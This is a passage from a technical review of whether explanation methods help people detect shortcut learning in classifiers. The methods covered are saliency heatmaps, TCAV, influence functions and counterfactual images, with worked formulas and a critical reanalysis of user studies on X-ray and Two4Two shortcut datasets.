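*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replies directly to the 2022 study and reports an even more basic problem with the measures. In tests on simple pictures of hearts and ovals, using artificial heatmaps, the cause-for-concern measure hardly distinguished an ideal heatmap from pure noise. The ideal heatmap, which marks the planted stripe or the place where it would be whenever a spurious network relies on it, scored 0.991. Noise scored 0.996, and both values count as bad results.

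The figure for noise is also surprising because Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images. The formula for SSIM suggests how both could be true. For two small patches $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

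The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero and depend on the range of values that the user specifies. If the noise is strong, $\sigma_{ab}$ is close to zero, the variances are large, and the similarity score is near 0. If the values in both heatmaps are tiny compared with the specified range, the constants dominate and the score is near 1, whatever the maps show. That probably explains the two results. A fixed scale from "weak" to "high" similarity is therefore unreliable unless everybody prepares their heatmaps the same way.

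### Traces that a program can read

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measures with a test on which guessing would score 50%. They trained a program to predict from a single explanation whether the network it came from had a shortcut. The pictures came from two collections of simple artificial shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the planted artefacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole picture. For each artefact, the researchers trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the program on explanations from 140 of these networks and tested it on explanations from the other 60.

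Some pictures had no artefact and came from classes that never had it in training. From Integrated Gradients heatmaps of these pictures, the program was right 59% to 69% of the time on dSprites and 98% to 100% on 3dshapes. A shortcut can therefore leave traces even in heatmaps of pictures unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues say people would see no obvious sign of the shortcut in these 3dshapes heatmaps, but they didn't test this on people.

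The experiment shows that heatmaps can contain more information about a network than people can get out of them. This doesn't help the engineer much, because somebody had to know the shortcut to build the program's training set, which consisted of labelled heatmaps of networks with the same shortcut. The experiment doesn't show that a program trained on networks that use a stripe would recognise a network that uses a tag.

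### Testing a concept by name

Users who have a suspicion can test it with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It begins with the direction in one layer of the network that separates, say, photographs of striped things from random photographs. Let $v_C$ be this direction for a concept $C$, scaled to length 1. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activity in layer $l$ for an image $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns that activity into the logit for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is then

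$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

If it is positive, a small step towards "striped" inside the network would raise the logit for "zebra" on this image. The TCAV score is the share of the images in the class for which this is so:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of images labelled with class $k$. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9.

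Any collection of photographs produces a direction, even if that direction is meaningless. The method therefore repeats the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random photographs for comparison, and rejects the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a tiny effect can score 1 if it is consistently positive. Like the $R^2$ in the Two4Two study, the score is a poor guide to how often the concept changes a prediction.

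The researchers tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. They trained four networks, which differed in how often the caption matched the picture, and checked what each relied on by removing the captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, how much they relied on each varied with how often the captions had matched in training. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely.

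Fifty paid online workers then looked at SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps from two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They reached the correct ranking only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. They were also very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

These people did not have the engineer's problem, because the question named both candidates. The result is evidence against the idea that heatmaps work well as long as the user knows what to look for. However, judging which of two cues matters more is harder than judging whether a network uses one of them at all. The experiment also doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because people interpreted only the heatmaps. The researchers compared the TCAV scores with the correct answers by computer.

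Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV on the hand X-rays with six medical concepts: three sets of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist marked these regions. They also made concepts for the planted signals. They compared spurious and normal networks with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution.

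When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes by name, the concept scores of spurious and normal networks differed significantly, but the scores for the blur did not. When they used only the six medical concepts, they found no significant difference for any of the signals. The finger joints look as important in a network that has learned the tag as in a normal one, so the engineer won't discover the tag by testing finger joints. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, especially with so few concepts, but there is little reason to expect the scores for a wrist to reveal a tag. TCAV also produced no false alarms for normal networks.

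Automatic concept discovery should remove the need to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. The researchers tried ACE, which divides images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. ACE can find a shortcut only if the segmentation program isolates it. The program isolated the tag in 25% of the images they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Training images and a misleading sign of quality

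The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the network's error for a given test image. For a tagged test image, spurious networks had more tagged images among the top-ranked training images than normal networks did. The same happened with the stripes and the blur, although TCAV could not detect the blur and, by the main figures, neither could the heatmaps. A person would still have to notice what the top-ranked images had in common. When the test images lacked the signal, the rankings for spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly.

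One common way to judge such a ranking is to count how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. This count rose for the spurious networks, presumably because only one class carries the tag, so a network that groups images by tag also groups images of that class. An engineer who used the count as a check would trust the network more because of the shortcut.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

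In the rating task with the dog-breed classifier, Adebayo and colleagues randomly told some of the 200 participants about possible shortcuts and left the others "blinded". Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. These are their median ratings on the scale from 1 to 5:

| What participants saw | Normal network, blinded | Normal network, told | Spurious network, blinded | Spurious network, told |
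|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The asterisks mark results the researchers found statistically significant. They conclude that no explanation led blinded participants to clearly reject the spurious network, and that among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only the TCAV users rejected it.

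Both statements fit the table, but the headline that explanations are ineffective for unknown shortcuts is too strong, because the explanations changed what people thought of the spurious network even without a warning. Blinded participants gave it a median rating of 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they saw any of the explanations.

For influential training images, this was probably general caution, since the median for the normal network was also 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, blinded people gave the normal network a median of 4 and the spurious one a median of 3, so they distinguished between the two. But 3 is only the middle of the scale, and it doesn't show whether anyone had identified the shortcut.

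The result for TCAV users who knew about possible shortcuts also looks weaker when compared with their ratings of the normal network. They gave the normal network a median of 3 and the spurious one 2, while blinded TCAV users gave 4 and 3, so the gap was one point in both groups. The warning may have made people rate both networks more harshly, which brought the spurious one down to the median of 2 needed to count as rejection, without helping them tell the networks apart. With SmoothGrad, the gap was also one point with or without the warning.

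Medians of whole-number ratings are too crude to settle this. A few people can move a median by a full point, and many can change their ratings without moving it. People who had the warning but no explanations gave the spurious network a higher median than the normal one, 4 against 3. Chance seems the most likely reason, and it could also explain a one-point gap elsewhere in the table. The full distributions, with the difference between each group's ratings of the two networks, would be much more informative.

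The table therefore doesn't show that people must already suspect a shortcut before explanations can help them. A better test would ask blinded participants to write down what they think the network uses, as in the wolf experiment. It should also independently vary whether participants are warned and whether their images contain the shortcut. The engineer's chances of finding the shortcut depend on both. Someone who has never thought about tags may still notice a brightly marked one.

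### Testing a suspicion directly

All three kinds of explanation require users to choose inputs based on the shortcut they suspect. For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues advise users to choose images that contain the suspected cue and to compute the map for the class associated with it. TCAV requires the right class and example images of the cue. A ranking of training images requires a test image with the cue.

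An explanation can be worth this effort if nobody can add the cue to an image or remove it. A network might, for example, use signs of a patient's sex on a chest X-ray that doctors can't see. For such cases, Achara and colleagues compare heatmaps from three networks: the one under examination, one trained on the same task with balanced data, in which the diagnosis is about equally common in men and women, and one trained to predict sex. They divide each image into regions, rank the regions by average heatmap value, and combine the rankings across the test set. If the examined network's ranking is closer to the sex-predicting network's than the balanced network's ranking is, the examined network may be using sex as a shortcut.

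The method doesn't require anyone to see the cue, and it can show which regions of the image are involved. In tests on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, its measures responded to the strength of the link between the attribute and the label in the training data. But somebody first has to name the attribute, label the images with it and train two more networks. With those labels, a developer could already check whether the network makes more mistakes for one sex than the other, although that check alone wouldn't show which parts of the image are responsible.

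The engineer can test for reliance on a hospital tag much more simply by pasting the tag onto ordinary X-rays and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used essentially this test to establish that their networks relied on the tag. Twenty X-rays would usually be enough to tell one of their spurious networks from a normal one, since the tag would change more than 17 predictions on average in the spurious network and fewer than two in the normal one. The engineer wouldn't need to know which class the tag belongs to, because the changed predictions would mostly switch to that class.

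This test measures how the tag affects the network's output, without anyone having to interpret a heatmap or judge how similar two maps are. Detecting a weaker shortcut would require more images. Pasting a patch of the same size without the letters would show whether any foreign object has the same effect. Covering the tag on X-rays that already have one would show whether the network can also perform its task without it, as long as the cover itself doesn't affect the output.

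## Can people find a shortcut from examples alone?

An engineer can test for a shortcut by pasting a hospital tag onto ordinary X-rays, but only after thinking of the tag. The easiest way to get such an idea is to look at the network's output on ordinary pictures. Two experiments with the Two4Two animals measured what people learn this way. In both, more than 80% of the participants identified the main cue, the position of the legs, but fewer than half identified the animal's colour as a cue.

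### Reading a sorted grid

In the sorted-example grid of Sixt and colleagues, the two outer columns are labelled "very certain", the next two "certain" and the middle one "unsure". The grid has no highlighting and no text explaining why the network gave a picture its score.

The viewer looks down a column for what the pictures share and across the columns for what changes. If the legs point inwards at one end and outwards at the other, the network probably uses them. If red and blue backgrounds are equally common in every column, it probably ignores the background. A clear Stretchy in the middle column, "unsure", must have something else about it that lowers its score, and the viewer can look for what that is. In the later study by Sixt and colleagues, though, 14 participants mentioned such pictures as a source of confusion.

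The grid shows which attributes vary with the score, but an attribute can do that without affecting the score. In the 2022 dataset, clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly had round ones, so even a network that used only the legs would produce a grid with cubes at one end and spheres at the other. To find out whether the blocks matter, a viewer would have to compare the scores of animals with unusual blocks for their type, such as a clear Peeky made of spheres, with those of similar animals with the usual blocks. The dataset contains few animals with unusual blocks, and any two pictures in the grid also differ in pose, colour and background.

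A grid for the wolf classifier would have the same problem. If all the wolves in the collection stand in snow, we would expect a column of wolves in snow whether the network recognises snow or wolves.

### Two studies with Peeky and Stretchy

Schuessler and colleagues showed a larger grid, with 30 rows and 150 pictures, to 30 people with academic degrees and some mathematical education. The participants rated on a seven-point scale how plausible it was that the network had learned various patterns. For the first 2022 study, Sixt and colleagues cut the grid to ten rows because pilot studies had shown that people's attention was limited. They recruited 50 people, excluded 7 because of their written answers, and analysed the responses of the other 43, who marked each attribute as "relevant" or "irrelevant".

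| Attribute | 2021 study: status and correct answers | First 2022 study: status and correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant, 83% | Relevant, 86% |
| Animal colour | Relevant, 43% | Relevant, 49% |
| Rotation | Relevant, 47% | Irrelevant, 72% (one question with bending) |
| Block shape | Irrelevant, no result under this name | Relevant, 74% |
| Background | Irrelevant, 83% | Irrelevant, 86% |
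| "Posture" | Irrelevant, 90% | See rotation |

The 2021 paper lists the irrelevant attributes as background and block shape when describing the task, but as background and posture in the results. It also announces six statements and describes only five. "Posture" may be a slip for block shape, or it may mean the bend of the spine. In the 2022 paper posture includes rotation, but it can hardly do so here, because rotation was one of the planted cues. So it isn't certain which attribute 90% of participants correctly judged irrelevant.

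In the 2022 study, the grid conveyed something about colour, though much less than about the legs. People called colour relevant 49% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they called the attributes that the network ignored relevant less often, at 14% for the background and 28% for the animal's posture. The percentages correspond to 90 hits out of 129 answers about used cues and 18 false alarms out of 86 answers about ignored ones. Pooled over everybody, that gives a sensitivity $d'$ of about 1.3, with a slight reluctance to say "relevant" ($c \approx +0.15$). Measured against the same false alarms, $d'$ is about 1.9 for the legs and 0.8 for colour.

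Sixt and colleagues compared the attributes with an exact McNemar test, which suits two answers from the same person. It ignores everybody who got both attributes right or both wrong, and tests whether the rest are split more unevenly than chance would explain. The difference between legs (37 people right) and colour (21) was highly significant (P < 0.0001). Assuming these counts are exact, P can be that low only if all 21 people who recognised the colour cue also recognised the legs. The difference between legs and block shape was not significant (P = 0.30). The preregistration planned one-sided tests, but the published ones are two-sided, which is stricter. The paper describes the second test in one place as being about the background, but the reported result is for shape, as planned.

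More participants identified block shape as relevant than colour, although the network relies much more on colour. This is probably because cubes and spheres separate the two ends of the grid so visibly. Participants who called shape relevant were counted as correct, but many of them would presumably have said the same about a network that ignored shape.

Both teams deliberately planted a cue that was hard to find, so 43% and 49% are not general rates at which people find shortcuts from examples. Schuessler and colleagues count it as a success that only about half of the participants noticed the two planted cues. More participants would have found a more obvious cue, as the results for the legs show.

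### Cues with exceptions

The colour cue is hard to find partly because it has exceptions. Many participants in the second study by Sixt and colleagues expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. One who had seen the grid noted that both animals came in blue and reasoned, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who argued this way missed the colour cue. Others thought in terms of tendencies. One wrote that Peekies were more likely to be blue and Stretchies pink, although this was "not always true".

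A simple case shows how badly the all-or-nothing rule does. Suppose that 70% of Peekies and 30% of Stretchies are blue, and a viewer sees ten of each. On average, three Peekies are not blue and three Stretchies are, so 6 of the 20 pictures break the rule "Peekies are blue and Stretchies aren't". The chance of seeing no exception at all is

$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008,$$

or less than one in a thousand. A viewer who drops a hypothesis at the first counterexample will practically always drop this one. Even if each picture followed the rule 95% of the time, 20 pictures would contain at least one exception in 64% of cases.

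People who accept exceptions have a different difficulty, because chance alone produces tendencies. If colour had nothing to do with the class and half of all animals were blue, the number of pictures that fit the rule would be like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. The chance of 14 or more is

$$\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.058.$$

The opposite pattern, with blue Stretchies, is just as likely, so an unrelated attribute will look at least this strong in one direction or the other about 12% of the time. A viewer who checks five unrelated attributes has a 46% chance of finding at least one that looks this strong. Chance can also make the real cue look weaker. In 39% of samples, fewer than 14 pictures fit the rule, even though the underlying rates really are 70% and 30%.

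So a viewer who counted perfectly, and called colour relevant whenever at least 14 of the 20 pictures fitted in one direction, would find the cue 61% of the time and raise a false alarm 12% of the time. Ten pictures per class are too few for a cue of this strength, so all-or-nothing reasoning is not the only reason people miss cues. With 30 per class and a threshold of 38 out of 60, the same viewer would find the cue about 90% of the time and raise a false alarm only 5% of the time.

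The 150-picture grid had 30 pictures in each outer column, yet only 43% of participants recognised the colour cue. This suggests that people don't count, or get tired before counting enough. But the strength of that cue is unknown, and the two studies used different networks and answer scales, so comparing them reveals little about the value of extra pictures.

The colour cue of 2022 was also hard to find because it appeared among the animals with ambiguous legs. Participants in the second 2022 study looked mainly at the two "very certain" columns and the "unsure" column. Most animals in the "very certain" columns have clear legs, so their colours were probably quite mixed. A better way to look for the cue is to pick out the animals with ambiguous legs and check whether the red ones are further towards Stretchy than the blue ones, but few people would think of doing this without being told.

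The evidence about reasoning styles comes from written justifications, and Sixt and colleagues don't say how many people reasoned in each way. A person who saw no pattern in the colours still had to justify the answer "irrelevant", and mentioning a counterexample is the natural way to do it. The reasoning would then be a result of missing the cue rather than the reason for it. The participant who accepted exceptions had seen counterfactual images instead of the grid, which may have made the tendency easier to notice. A study could easily test whether the reasoning makes people miss the cue by telling half of the participants in the tutorial that a relevant attribute can have exceptions.

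### Training images that shaped a prediction

A grid shows whatever pictures fall into each column, while an influence ranking lists the training images that contributed most to a particular prediction. If all of those images have a hospital tag, the viewer has good reason to suspect that the model relies on it.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a technique from classical statistics and applied it to neural networks. An influence function estimates how the network's confidence in a prediction would change if one training image counted slightly more. In the form used by Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, the score of training example $z_i$ for an input $x$ with prediction $\hat{y}$ is

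$$I(z_i) = \nabla_\theta L(x,\hat{y})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta^2 L(z_j).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, and $L$ is the loss, a number that is large if the network gives the label in question a low probability. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$ is the direction in which a change to the weights would increase the loss on the training example fastest. Giving the example more importance pushes the weights the opposite way.
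- $H$, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over all $n$ training examples curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse allows large movements in directions that hardly affect the other examples and only small ones in directions that would spoil the network's answers to them.
- $\nabla_\theta L(x,\hat{y})$ translates the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the new input.

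A positive score means the example supports the prediction, so removing it should lower the network's confidence. A negative score means the example works against the prediction.

The mathematics is exact only for models much simpler than a neural network, so Han and colleagues checked it by retraining. They used BERT, a language model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Removing the 10% of training examples with the highest scores lowered the network's confidence by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference. Calculating the scores took about ten minutes for every new input, even with only 10,000 training examples. Computing time is less of an obstacle now, and *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software for this kind of analysis that works with very large language models.

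Han and colleagues then used influence functions to look for a known shortcut. Networks trained on this task tend to answer "yes" if the two sentences share many words. One test item asked whether "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the network correctly said yes. The training examples ranked most influential were on unrelated topics, but in each the second sentence largely repeated words from the first. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price".

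To check this over the whole training set, the researchers plotted each training example's score against the overlap between its two sentences and fitted a parabola. The parabola curves upwards if examples with a lot of overlap tend to have very high or very low scores. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for test items built to have complete overlap and 0.00065 for ordinary ones. When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence of some items, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, and the coefficient for negation, another known shortcut, rose from −0.0011 to +0.0003. So the rankings changed with the cue in the input, which is hard to explain if the rankings only reflected how common each cue was in the training data.

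Earlier work had identified the overlap shortcut, so the researchers knew what to look for, and they didn't test whether anyone else would notice it. They also warn that finding a cue in the top-ranked examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the network used it. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, accordingly first searches the data for suspicious patterns and then tests causally which of them the network relies on.

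### When the top-ranked images look ordinary

The training images with the most influence on a prediction usually resemble the input in many ways. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the example of a photograph of a samosa. The training images that support the label most are other samosas, with the same triangular shape and golden-brown colour and a similar arrangement on the plate. A network could produce this list whether it recognised samosas by their shape or by the plate, and most viewers would find the list reassuring in either case.

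The viewer needs to know how common the suspected cue is in the whole class. Suppose 9 of the 10 top-ranked wolves are standing in snow. If 40% of the wolves in the training data are in snow, a random ten would include at least nine in snow only about 0.2% of the time, so the ranking is strong evidence that snow matters. If 95% are in snow, a random ten would include at least nine 91% of the time, so the ranking adds no evidence. A ranking within the class is therefore least informative about the shortcuts that are most consistent in the training data, which are the ones a network is most likely to learn.

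It helps to choose an input that the network gets wrong. If a husky in snow gets the label "wolf", and the top-ranked images are wolves that look nothing like it except for the snow, the shared cue is much easier to pick out. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, built a test on this principle. They altered some of the training images of one class in a fixed way, so that about 3% of all training images had the mark. After training, they put the mark on test images from the other classes and kept those that the network now assigned to the marked class. The network had clearly fallen for the mark on these images, so a good method should rank a marked training image first. These are the percentages of test images for which each method did:

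| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, last layer only | 0% | 0% |
| DualView | 76% | 43% |
| Representer points | 100% | 60% |
| Gradient similarity | 98% | Not tested |
| Gradient similarity, approximated | 95% | 50% |
| Random ranking | 3% | 3% |

DualView and representer points both retrain the network's last layer and divide its output among the training images. Gradient similarity checks whether a small training step on one image would also change the output for another.

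Influence functions never ranked a marked image first. This conflicts with the claim by Han and colleagues that a cue the network uses must appear among the most influential examples. The formula may explain why. The score contains $\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$, which is tiny for a training image that the network classifies very confidently. The mark makes an image easy to classify, so marked images get small gradients and low scores. Images with high loss, such as mislabelled ones, get high scores, which fits the same study's finding that influence functions were the best method for finding mislabelled images.

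The zeros are also uncertain evidence. Yolcu and colleagues applied influence functions only to the last layer, to save time, and checked only the top-ranked image. On the photographs, the mark affected the network so little that only 72 test images were left, and a random ranking would also score zero on that many about 11% of the time. In the experiment with hand X-rays, tagged images became more common near the top of an influence ranking when the network relied on the tag. So influence functions can reveal a shortcut, but not seeing one among the top-ranked images doesn't show that the network has none.

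Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, also found that influence functions often returned odd, untypical images. They preferred the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

$$S(z_i, x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_i)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(x)\|\;\|\nabla_\theta L(z_i)\|}$$

Dividing by the lengths keeps an image from getting a high score just because its loss is large. The formula also leaves out the Hessian, so it takes much less computation. Bacha and George add a heatmap to the training image to show which pixels most affect its similarity score.

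They tested the combination on a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. The training images of sheep had a red square in the bottom right corner and the test images did not, so the network often misclassified the test sheep as cows. Grad-CAM, applied to one of these misclassified images, mostly highlighted the sheep. It couldn't highlight the square because the image had none. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the heatmaps of those images highlighted the square.

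This is promising for an engineer who has the training data but no tagged X-rays to test. However, the ranking itself adds little if every training sheep had the square, as the description suggests, because a random selection of sheep would have shown it too. The heatmap on the training image is more informative because it separates the square from the sheep. In a further experiment, Bacha and George varied the share of dogs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. The more dogs had the patch, the more the network relied on it and the more of the brightest heatmap pixels fell inside it. They did not test whether people would notice the patch, rare or common.

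Researchers can now run tests of this kind on new methods without building their own. The toolkit *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates methods that trace predictions to training data. Its page on PyPI, the Python software index, lists a ready-made shortcut test with handwritten digits. Such a benchmark measures how a method ranks training examples, but doesn't test whether people can find the shortcut by looking at them.

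### People looking at influential examples

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, showed people influential examples, though with text rather than images. They planted cues in film reviews, for instance by adding one of six neutral adjectives to positive reviews, and trained a network to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Nine graduate students who worked on language technology or machine learning looked at ten misclassified reviews per task and tried to name the planted cue. The students could also test the network on their own text.

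| What participants saw | Cues identified | Texts tried on the network | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| The misclassified review with important words highlighted | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

With influential reviews alone, the participants found almost nothing and mostly gave up early. A long review contains hundreds of words, any of which might explain its influence. A program had similar trouble finding another cue, the numerical ratings that some reviewers write into their text. When it counted all the words in the most influential reviews, ratings never ranked in the top five. When it counted only the word that the gradient marked as most important in each review, ratings ranked in the top five for 98% of the test reviews.

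Only nine people took part, and each saw each method with a different kind of cue, so the exact percentages mean little. But the gap between 3.7% and 47.0% is unlikely to be due to chance. Images should be somewhat easier than reviews, because a viewer can take in ten photographs at a glance and a red square stands out more than an extra adjective. A cue like the colour of a Stretchy is plainly visible but has many exceptions, so finding it is more like the task with the reviews. In the dog-breed experiment, people saw influential training images without a warning, but this doesn't settle the question because the experiment recorded their ratings of the network and not the cues they suspected.

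*The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a larger experiment with a different task, in which people decided whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Showing them the most similar training images helped with the varied categories of ImageNet but not with dog breeds, probably because someone who doesn't know the breeds can't easily tell whether the dog in the photograph is the same breed as the dogs in the training images.

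That experiment tested whether people can judge single predictions, which is a different skill from finding a shortcut. A network that recognises huskies by the grass will correctly label every husky on grass. A person who sees such a husky next to three similar huskies should accept the label, without learning that the network relies on the grass.

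## Do counterfactual images beat plain examples?

The pictures in a sorted grid differ in several ways at once, so a viewer can't tell which difference changed the score. In principle, a counterfactual image keeps the same animal and changes only what is needed to get a different score. That should make a cue like the colour of a Stretchy much easier to find. Sixt and colleagues tested this in their main study by comparing the grid with counterfactual images and with automatically discovered concepts.

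### Turning a new score back into an image

An ordinary classifier discards information on the way to its answer, so nobody can work back from its internal features to the picture. Sixt and colleagues therefore used an invertible neural network, in which every step also runs backwards. The network $\varphi$ turns an image $x$ into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$, and the inverse $\varphi^{-1}$ turns those features back into the same image. The logit is a weighted sum of the features,

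$$f(x) = w^{\top} z + b,$$

where $w$ contains one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. To change the logit, the program adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the weights to the features and inverts the result:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w).$$

The new image has the features $z + \alpha w$, so its logit is

$$f(\tilde{x}) = w^{\top}(z + \alpha w) + b = f(x) + \alpha\, w^{\top} w.$$

The term $w^{\top} w$ is the sum of the squared weights, a fixed positive number. The logit therefore changes by exactly $\alpha\, w^{\top} w$, and the program can reach any target score $y^{*}$ by setting $\alpha = (y^{*} - f(x))/(w^{\top} w)$. If $w^{\top} w$ were 10, an animal with a logit of −3 would need $\alpha = 0.5$ to reach +2.

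Many other steps would change the logit by the same amount, but the step along $w$ is the shortest, because any step $s$ changes the logit by $w^{\top} s \leq \|w\|\,\|s\|$, with equality only if $s$ points in the same direction as $w$. But the shortest step in feature space isn't necessarily the change to the picture that looks smallest to a person.

The same network computes the score and generates the image, so the image has the intended score. A separate image generator could produce an image that the classifier scores quite differently. To make the images look realistic, the researchers trained the network to classify the animals correctly and, at the same time, to model what Two4Two pictures look like in general.

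Each row was based on one real animal, which participants did not see. The row ran from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.

### The main study

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people and randomly assigned 80 to each type of explanation. They predicted that counterfactual images would beat the grid because the grid doesn't clearly point out the relevant features. They also predicted that concepts would do worse than the grid, because highlighting a region can't separate attributes that occupy the same pixels. After the exclusions, 192 people remained. These are the percentages who judged each attribute correctly:

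| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactual images (62 people) | Sorted grid (71 people) | Discovered concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Rotation and bending | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
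| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The scores were not normally distributed, so the researchers used rank-based tests. A Kruskal–Wallis test found that the three groups differed (P < 0.001). Wilcoxon rank-sum tests, corrected for two comparisons, compared each explanation group with the grid group. The concept group did much worse than the grid group (P < 0.001, effect size 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1). The counterfactual group did not do significantly better (P = 0.441, effect size 0.091).

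This doesn't show that counterfactual images and the grid are equally good. If we treat all the answers as independent, the difference of 3.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true difference could be a benefit of 9 points or a small disadvantage. Groups that see the same kind of display can also differ by more than 3.7 points. In the first 2022 study, people with a grid of the same design scored 73.4% overall, 7 points below the grid group in the main study.

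The small lead is even less certain because more people were excluded from the counterfactual group (18) than from the grid group (9). If all of them had scored 50%, the average for guessing, including them would have put both groups at about 77%. They might have scored higher, but the lead could be due entirely to the exclusions.

The effect of counterfactual images also differed between attributes. With them, everybody recognised the legs (P < 0.001 compared with the grid) and more people recognised the colour cue (P = 0.033), but fewer correctly dismissed the background (P = 0.033). Block shape and the animal's posture showed no significant difference. Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered these comparisons. That hardly matters for the legs, because the result is so strong, but the colour and background results would be worth repeating before anyone relies on them.

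There is good reason to expect the benefit for colour, because viewers can learn almost nothing about the role of colour from the animals with clear legs in a grid. A step along $w$ changes everything that contributes to the score, including the colour of animals with clear legs. Each row therefore shows a colour shift that would be hard to see in the data, and the viewer doesn't have to weigh exceptions such as blue Stretchies.

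### Better judgement or more suspicion?

More people called colour relevant with counterfactual images, but more people also called the background relevant. Sensitivity and the response criterion can help to separate better judgement from a greater readiness to say "relevant". The following figures are a calculation from the group percentages, with colour as the used cue and the background as the ignored one:

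| | Counterfactual images | Sorted grid |
|---|---|---|
| Called colour relevant ($H$) | 0.823 | 0.592 |
| Called the background relevant ($F$) | 0.210 | 0.042 |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.93 + 0.81 = 1.73 | 0.23 + 1.73 = 1.96 |
| Criterion $c$ | −0.06 | +0.75 |

On these two attributes, the counterfactual group was no better at telling a used cue from an ignored one. Its sensitivity was 0.23 lower, but the margin of error is about 0.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the group with the grid was reluctant to call either attribute relevant. The difference in this reluctance, measured by the criterion, is 0.8, with a margin of about 0.4.

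Choosing these two attributes makes the counterfactual images look worse than they do over the whole test. If we pool all three used cues and both ignored ones, sensitivity is about 2.0 with counterfactual images and 1.8 with the grid, a difference that is again well within the margin of error. The criterion still differs clearly, at −0.33 with counterfactual images and +0.07 with the grid. In both calculations, the counterfactual images may have made people more willing to say "relevant" without making them better at telling used cues from ignored ones.

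However, a general increase in suspicion doesn't fit the remaining answers. People called rotation and bending relevant 29% of the time with counterfactual images and 30% with the grid, and they called block shape relevant slightly less often with counterfactual images. More likely, people called an attribute relevant if they saw it change along a row. This rule finds the colour cue, but it fails whenever an image changes in a way that doesn't matter to the network.

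### Why did the background change?

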